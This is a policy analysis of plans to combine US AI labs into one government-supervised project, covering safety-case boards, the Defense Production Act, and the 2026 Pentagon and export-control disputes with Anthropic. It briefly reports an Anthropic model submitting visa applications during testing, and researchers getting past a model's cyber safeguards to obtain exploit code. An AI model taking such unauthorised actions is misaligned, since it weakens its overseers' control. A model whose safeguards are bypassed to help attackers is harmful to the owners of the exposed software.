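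The project would also have to stop before and after the main phase of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each stop, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe enough. Nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

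Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, which would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go on. The committee in *AI 2027* slowed down because six of its ten members voted to. If continuing had required a two-thirds vote, four members could have stopped the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians with technical expertise on the board, and an act of Congress to make its decisions binding. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and the committee could ignore their advice. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations,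 the AGI board would have binding powers, but only over technical safety. Other officials would decide how to use the AI and how to deal with foreign governments.

Auditors would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. They might work under a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to examine spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The risk team would be separate from the people choosing between speed and safety, because they may be tempted to adjust risk estimates to suit their choice. The office tracking China's progress would also be independent of the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

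A single project could keep these rules more easily than several competing labs could. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, lets the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer is overtaking it. A single project would face that pressure only from developers abroad.

Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following the rules strictly would therefore have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A president who had started the project to beat China might not accept a pause, and would also nominate the board's members. Legal independence would help the board resist, but only if Congress kept supporting it. She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside her report's scope.

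### Where the plans agree and what they leave out

The four documents differ on money and command, but in all of them the people who build AI today would go on building it, with the government supervising, protecting or directing them. None requires the state to buy the labs outright. In all four, the project should also be able to slow down. Aschenbrenner writes of using some of America's lead to work on safety, and Harris and Harris would halt development if security or control failed. The case for merging the labs is therefore partly a case for caution, which is easy to miss when people talk about a race.

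None of the plans settles what the owners would receive. The formula in Harris and Harris divides future revenue, but it sets no price for a lab and doesn't cover the case where the project never has anything safe to sell. The token payments in *AI 2027* work only because the companies agree to them.

Staff who refuse to take part are a harder problem, because a few hundred people hold much of the necessary knowledge. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. In *AI 2027*, security checks push out some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety, and employee protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, so strict vetting could remove many people who were willing to stay. Hastings-Woodhouse would let staff object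 and halt a training run. But nobody explains whether a researcher who turned the project down could join a foreign lab or start a new one.

Customers receive even less attention. Aschenbrenner expects civilian products after the emergency, and Harris and Harris want a way for the project's inventions to reach the market. Neither plan covers the businesses and public services that already depend on a particular lab's models. If the government moved that lab's compute to a rival, someone would have to keep the old models running or help their users switch, and either would take chips and engineers away from the project.

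## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*AI 2027* describes a president who uses the Defense Production Act to combine AI labs. No president has done this, and the Act contains no power to merge companies. The closest test came in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. The Pentagon then turned to other laws, so the courts never had to decide what the Act allows.

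### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Three of its seven original titles remain.

Title I contains the powers to compel, which Rozenshtein (2026) divides in two in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The milder power lets the government issue priority orders, such as those with a DX rating. The government uses it regularly, for software as well as hardware. Applied to an AI lab, it would give the military faster access to the same models that other customers use.

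The stronger power lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions of his choosing. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the Covid-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Otherwise it has hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein cites.

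The Commerce Department's regulations describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for defence orders. An allotment limits how much of a resource a company may use for a particular purpose. A directive can require a company to stop making something, or to divert a resource from one use to another. A president who wanted to stop a lab from training frontier models would probably start with allotments and directives, for example by capping the number of chips the lab could use for training.

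The president must make two findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot be met in another way without seriously disrupting civilian supply (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Advanced AI chips might well qualify, but a trained model is harder to describe as scarce because copying it costs almost nothing.

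Title III lets the government use money rather than orders to expand the supply of things the country needs for defence. It can give companies loans, loan guarantees, and subsidies, and buy or promise to buy what they produce. The administration planned to spend up to $150 million of Title III money on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, which put the Pentagon in line to become the company's largest shareholder. This was a new use of Title III, which doesn't explicitly mention buying shares.

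Even a large Title III budget would be too small to buy the AI industry. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act in the 2027 budget year, including $6.4 billion for critical materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The full request is about 1.5 per cent of what Anthropic was briefly worth on its first day of trading.

Title VII contains several powers. One allows the government to demand information from companies, and was the basis for the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Another, section 708, allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision through "voluntary agreements". If they are sued under antitrust law for doing so, they can cite the agreement in their defence.

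That protection applies only if the president finds a possible threat to national defence and the attorney general concludes that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. It covers only what companies do under the agreement, which expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made such agreements with medical suppliers during the pandemic. On 11 June 2026, Trump declared that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. His memorandum concerned munitions but used the wording of section 708, so it seems to have been a first step towards agreements between arms manufacturers.

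### The power Congress let lapse

Title II of the original Act also let the president requisition property for national defence, with payment to the owner. Congress let this power lapse in 1953. Without it, a president who wanted to seize an AI lab would need authority from another law or from the Constitution.

President Truman tried to rely on those constitutional powers in April 1952. He feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave American troops in Korea short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

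Title II was still in force then, but the administration had not used it, calling its procedures too slow for the emergency. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. A president who seized OpenAI today would have a weaker legal position than Truman in one respect, because Congress no longer authorizes requisitioning. The companies would argue that Congress had deliberately withheld that power.

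Some narrower seizure laws remain. Under a 1948 law, the president can place an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and if the company refuses to fill it, the government may take over its plant. It is unclear whether this law could apply to a data centre that serves millions of civilian customers. Even if it did, it would let the government operate the data centre without giving it ownership of the company.

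### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon at first accepted the company's terms, which prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

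Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February. He demanded that the company accept the new language by Friday 27 February and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it didn't. On Thursday, Anthropic refused to give up either restriction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

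Rozenshtein's analysis, published the day after the meeting while the threat was still open, depends on two questions. One is whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it can. Baker disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Supreme Court had also become sceptical of the executive branch finding sweeping powers in vague laws, and had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

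The other question is whether the Pentagon was asking for an existing product or a new one. If it only wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model's weights would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it offered Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government, but he cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had an easy case.

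Retraining Claude to remove its built-in refusals would look much more like making a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, which one federal judge rejected. But the FBI relied on a weaker law, so the comparison only partly supports Anthropic's case. Anthropic might also claim that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech by making its model express values the company rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model is speech.

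Hegseth never tested these arguments. After the deadline passed, he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category meant for products that could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

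As Rozenshtein had noted, the label was hard to reconcile with the original threat. An order under Title I would have implied that Claude was essential to national defence, whereas the label implied that it was too dangerous for the military to use.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

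On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk the law covered. The two judges accepted Hegseth's concern that an AI with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the case.

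The two rulings' effects are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling stops it from banning those contractors from all business with Anthropic. The courts thus left the government with wide freedom to choose what it buys, but much less to stop others from doing business with a company. A forced merger would need the kind of power that Lin refused to allow, though a president would presumably rely on a different law.

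The episode is also some evidence about whether threats work. Baker has written that the possibility of using the Act can be enough to get a company to agree, and Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth might not need to win in court. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But Anthropic refused within two days. The company says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it completed a record share offering eight months later.

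Hegseth could give up on Anthropic because its rivals were willing to supply the military. A president trying to merge the labs would not have that alternative. If the project needed Anthropic's researchers or its newest model, the government would have to obtain the company's consent or prove in court that it could proceed without that consent.

The courts could also act too late to matter. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Rozenshtein expected a company facing an order under the Act to comply under protest, since wilful disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes do this within days. If the order required the company to give its model weights to a rival, those days would be decisive, because a later ruling could not erase what the rival's researchers had learned.

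### Could the president order a merger?

Suppose the president chose OpenAI to run a single project and told Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX to contribute. He would want their compute, model weights, researchers and perhaps their shares, and the law treats each differently.

Compute would be the easiest to get. The Pentagon could give OpenAI a priority contract, and OpenAI would then pass the priority on to the companies that rent out chips. Google already sells cloud computing and SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, so neither could easily claim that it doesn't offer this service. They would be paid, and Section 707 of the Act would protect them from damages if complying with the order made them break other contracts.

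Customers who lost their place in the queue might receive no compensation. In 1918 the government took a steel company's entire output for the year, which left a firm called Omnia unable to collect steel it had contracted to buy at a low price. Omnia sued under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A business that had reserved chips in one of Google's data centres could be in the same position.

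Google would have a better case against an order that took the chips it uses to train its own models. Such an order would go well beyond buying a service that Google sells to the public, and the government would have to rely on the little-used allocation power. A court might doubt that Congress meant a law about defence supplies to let the president shut down a company's main research programme for a competitor's benefit. The government's case for ordering Google to sell its data centres would be weaker still, because the Act's provision for compulsory purchase was in the title that Congress let lapse. Even if a court allowed the sale, the Takings Clause would normally require the government to pay the market price, not the token payments in *AI 2027*.

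Model weights would be harder to obtain than compute. The government could argue that they are "materials", which the Act defines to include products and the technical information needed to use them. But leading labs don't offer the weights of their best closed models to competing labs, so Anthropic could say that the president was demanding a product it had never sold. This raises Rozenshtein's second question again, and Anthropic would have a stronger case here than in the dispute over contract terms.

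Anthropic could also demand compensation for its weights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so one forced disclosure could destroy most of its value. Anthropic would argue that it had lost the basis of its whole business, and judges would have to value a model with no comparable sales. The claim might not stop the transfer, because courts usually let a taking go ahead if the owner can sue for payment afterwards, but it could leave the Treasury with an enormous bill.

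The president could not order the researchers to move. Title I excludes "contracts of employment" from the contracts the president can prioritize, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The government might require Anthropic to provide engineering services to OpenAI, since the Act covers services, but it could not stop an engineer from resigning. The Act also provides for a reserve of industry executives who can serve in government during an emergency, but they are volunteers. A project that needed a few hundred particular people would therefore have to persuade them to join, even if the government could compel their employers.

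Combining the companies' shares has the least support in the Act. Title I covers materials, services and facilities, and none of these words naturally describes a shareholder's stake in a company. The government might use Title III to buy a minority stake, as it did at MP Materials, if the company wanted to sell one. A president who ordered shareholders to exchange their Anthropic shares for OpenAI shares would have no clause to cite, like Truman, who had no statutory authority for the seizure of steel mills that the Supreme Court struck down in *Youngstown*.

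A merger that the companies agreed to would avoid that problem but would still be subject to the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. The president could tell the Justice Department not to object, but state attorneys general and private parties harmed by the merger could still sue. The companies' directors, and usually their shareholders, would also have to approve the deal.

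Congress could remove most of these obstacles by passing a new law. After Penn Central and other railways in the north-east went bankrupt in the 1970s, it passed a law that transferred much of their track and equipment to a new company, Conrail. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974 because the railways' creditors could sue the government if they received too little. The railways were losing money and had few alternatives, whereas the AI labs' shareholders have trillions of dollars to defend. Still, the case suggests that Congress can combine private companies if it pays for them.

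### The voluntary route

Section 708 offers a way for the labs to combine their work while remaining separately owned. With the attorney general's approval, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could agree to pool compute for one training run, share their models and put a joint team in charge. If the team controlled all their frontier work, this would amount to a merger. Unlike an informal arrangement, the agreement would give the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

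The section fits this purpose imperfectly. Congress wrote it for preparedness programmes and for expanding production and supply, and a court might not count ending competition in AI research as either. The attorney general would also have to explain why the companies could not meet the same need by sharing security information or reserving some compute for the government. Because agreements expire, a lab that gave up its own research could lose the legal protection before it was ready to compete again.

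The Act doesn't settle how free a company's consent must be. The "voluntary" merger Aschenbrenner predicted could happen under pressure like the ultimatum to Anthropic. A president could offer the labs a voluntary agreement while threatening to allocate their compute if they refused. Each lab would have to guess, with little precedent, whether a court would uphold the allocation.

### An Act due to expire

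Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, and the version in force during the dispute with Anthropic was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Act had lapsed from October to November 2025 before Congress renewed it.

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026 to approve a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. Nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed rewriting the DPA as part of the annual defence bill.

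Two of the Modernization Act's changes would affect a merger. The president could use Title I's priority powers only during a natural disaster, a public health emergency or a national emergency that he had declared. He could easily meet the last condition, since presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are in force. The limits on buying shares are stricter. The government could not use the Act to raise its stake in a company to 15 per cent or more. It could buy shares only if the company was unable to raise money privately on reasonable terms, which is hardly true of OpenAI or Anthropic, and it would have to sell them as soon as commercially feasible.

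Congress chose a short extension instead. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August draft of a temporary funding bill, moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the funding bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill extended the Act. Lawmakers could extend the Act again in the next funding bill or agree on a longer renewal. The renewals of 2014 and 2019 lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

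If Congress missed the December deadline, the president would lose the power to place priority orders under the Act, allocate compute or spend Title III money. The president might still be able to place some priority orders under other laws. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used such laws, including the one from 1948, to keep military priority orders going. But those laws are about supplying the armed forces and would be a poor basis for reorganizing a civilian industry.

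Four sections of the Act have no expiry date. Section 104 prevents the president from using the Act to control wages or prices without Congress's approval. Section 707 protects companies that obey orders, section 708 covers voluntary agreements, and section 721 covers government reviews of foreign investment. If the rest of the Act lapsed, the president could no longer use it to force the labs to contribute to a single project, but the labs could still agree to one and claim section 708's antitrust defence.

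## How Washington tightened its hold on separate labs in 2026

Nobody yet knows how much power the Defense Production Act gives the government over AI labs, but the Trump administration found other ways to influence them in 2026. It used export law to force Anthropic's newest models offline, asked OpenAI to limit a launch, talked of taking shares in several companies, and obtained safety commitments from all five leading American labs. No labs merged. The table matches each action with the nearest rung on the ladder of state involvement.

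| When | Step | Could a lab refuse? | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Government testing before release; Pentagon agreements with eight companies | Yes | Regulation; contracts |
| 2 June | Executive order on early government access | Yes | Regulation |
| 5 June | Trump's talk of equity stakes | Only a proposal | Equity stake |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | No | Control over use |
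| June–July | Government say over the first users of new models | Disputed | Control over use |
| August | Unpublished framework for reviewing models | Yes, on paper | Regulation, close to control over use |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Yes | Regulation |
| October | Task force instruction on rogue AI behaviour | Unclear | Regulation |
| November | "National champions" export programme | Yes | Contracts |
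| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | Yes | Regulation |

### Early access by agreement

In May the government was still relying mainly on agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Pentagon also announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Having eight suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them.

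On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", drawing on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government such a model up to 30 days before other early users receive it, and may work with officials to choose those users. Both steps are voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

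### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

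At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

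*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the letter's legal basis. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation for cases where military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain an American product.

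Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

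The evidence of danger was mixed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and warned that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. It later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But the British government's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards a technique that would defeat Fable 5's safeguards much more broadly, so officials had some reason to worry beyond Amazon's findings.

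Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's call. He told lawmakers that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, roughly 100 organisations according to Quartz (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Fortune (2026) took the continuing restrictions as a sign that officials remained wary of the technology even with Anthropic's safeguards.

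The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, provide staff and compute for joint testing, and report misuse quickly.

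Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His letter reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

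The export order gave the administration a stronger threat than the one Pete Hegseth had made in February. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's ultimatum and kept selling to other customers, but it obeyed the export order within hours. The rule about foreign employees could matter even more than the lost sales, because much of Anthropic's research staff might have been unable to work on the company's best model if the order had lasted. A president who wanted the labs to join a single project could offer to lift such an order in return. But he could not use it to move a lab's chips or weights to a rival, and Anthropic would have had time to challenge a longer order in court.

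### Who may use a new model first

On the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users, OpenAI announced a limited release of its next models, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks.

The arrangement soon looked less temporary. On 17 July, CNBC reported that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners could join a model's launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these partners themselves (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases and told reporters that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

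The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a request that officials call voluntary can still put pressure on a lab after what happened to Anthropic in June. Quartz reports that OpenAI accepted the restricted list for GPT-5.6 only after officials had pressed it to delay, which is evidence of government control over one launch. The evidence for a standing power to approve partners is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources and the White House denies it.

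Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to a review framework, which the administration did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from reports and people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A lab may submit a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the government holds the model in a high-security environment, and the lab's own employees may have only limited access.

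Under that last condition, a month of restricted access might slow work on a lab's next model as well as delay sales of the current one, because labs use unreleased models for their own research. A lab that refused a review could keep using its model, unless officials found another way to stop it, while a rival that agreed to one waited.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. This spares some smaller American companies a review, but they fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval. If customers do, the number of American labs near the frontier could fall without a merger.

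Critics objected to the secrecy too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view.

Competition with China, however, gave officials a reason not to delay American models, since each week of delay gives Chinese developers another week to catch up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent test. Sacks called its performance "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

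### Shares in the labs

On 5 June, a week before the export order, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for public ownership days earlier, and parts of Trump's movement were attacking the AI companies over job losses and concentrated power.

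Trump said he had discussed the idea with AI executives. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* cites four people familiar with the matter who said his remarks surprised some of the leading companies. By early July, Sam Altman was reportedly floating his own version, which was smaller than Sanders's proposal. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says the leading AI companies would each give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

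Altman's version would bring in a lot of money for the public but give the government little control. Five per cent of Anthropic would have been worth more than $100 billion at its first-day peak. But the founders of Anthropic and SpaceX would still outvote the government, which would have to negotiate special rights, such as a veto or a board seat, to gain much say over research. Altman also could not commit the other companies. Giving away 5 per cent of a company would dilute or reduce its existing shareholders' holdings.

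Owning a stake in every lab could still change what the government wanted. A fund that owned part of each would profit from the industry as a whole and have less reason to favor one company, so it might support a merger that ended expensive competition. Yet Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia already hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two remain rivals. Shared ownership makes a merger easier to negotiate, but it still requires the support of someone with control.

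The government would also have a conflict of interest. Officials who reviewed a new model for safety would be deciding whether to delay profits that partly belonged to the state.

### The Accord and the task force

The administration then turned to how the companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title does not mean the signatories planned to build superintelligence together. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the executives at the meeting.

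The signatories of the Super Intelligence Accord promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no binding rules, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

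Within a week Trump had announced a task force to oversee AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Harris and Harris had thought the Energy Department was the most likely to oversee a single project. Clayton's appointment instead put an intelligence official in charge of overseeing separate companies.

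The task force began by telling AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their systems. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this incident prompted the instruction.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the Accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company has less than a month to find an auditor, who will have to start before those standards exist. The deadlines still make the Accord easier to judge, because outsiders can see whether each company has hired an auditor.

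### Many national champions

In November 2026, the Commerce Department used the phrase "national champions" in an export programme that names many firms. These firms remain separate, and some compete with one another, so the phrase does not mark a step towards a merger.

The administration's AI export policy dates from July 2025, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers full packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risk and help from diplomats. In return, the companies must say which countries they want to sell to and who will build, own and run the data centres. They must also obey export controls and American rules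 on investing abroad.

Each group needs a model, but groups can offer different models, and one chip maker might supply several groups. The government would be helping both OpenAI and Google compete for foreign customers, much as an export bank might finance sales by two aircraft makers. This support is closest to the contracts rung, although the conditions on who may buy also give officials some control over use.

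### Public ownership and its opponents

The events of 2026 strengthened the case for nationalization in one respect and weakened it in another. The export order showed that the state could stop a dangerous release without owning the lab. But it left the same people deciding what to build and receiving most of the profits, so Spencer Ackerman's objection to oligarchs owning the labs still applies. A 5 per cent public stake would give the public some of the profits without changing who decides what to build.

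Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reports. He thought it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. He would still object if the labs stayed private but officials could delay their products without publishing their reasons.

Public ownership could make the labs answer to voters instead of the owners, whom Ackerman distrusts. But Thierer distrusts the officials, and in 2026 public ownership would have put the labs under an administration that would not publish its own review rules. An act of Congress could reduce that problem by setting public criteria and allowing appeals, but it would leave the labs with their current owners unless Congress also decided to buy them out.

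Lab leaders offered the government much less than nationalization. Altman's reported idea would leave 95 per cent of each company's equity with other shareholders. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the same rules should apply to every frontier developer. Both positions suit companies that want to stay independent, which justifies caution but not rejection.

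### Preparing for a merger or replacing one

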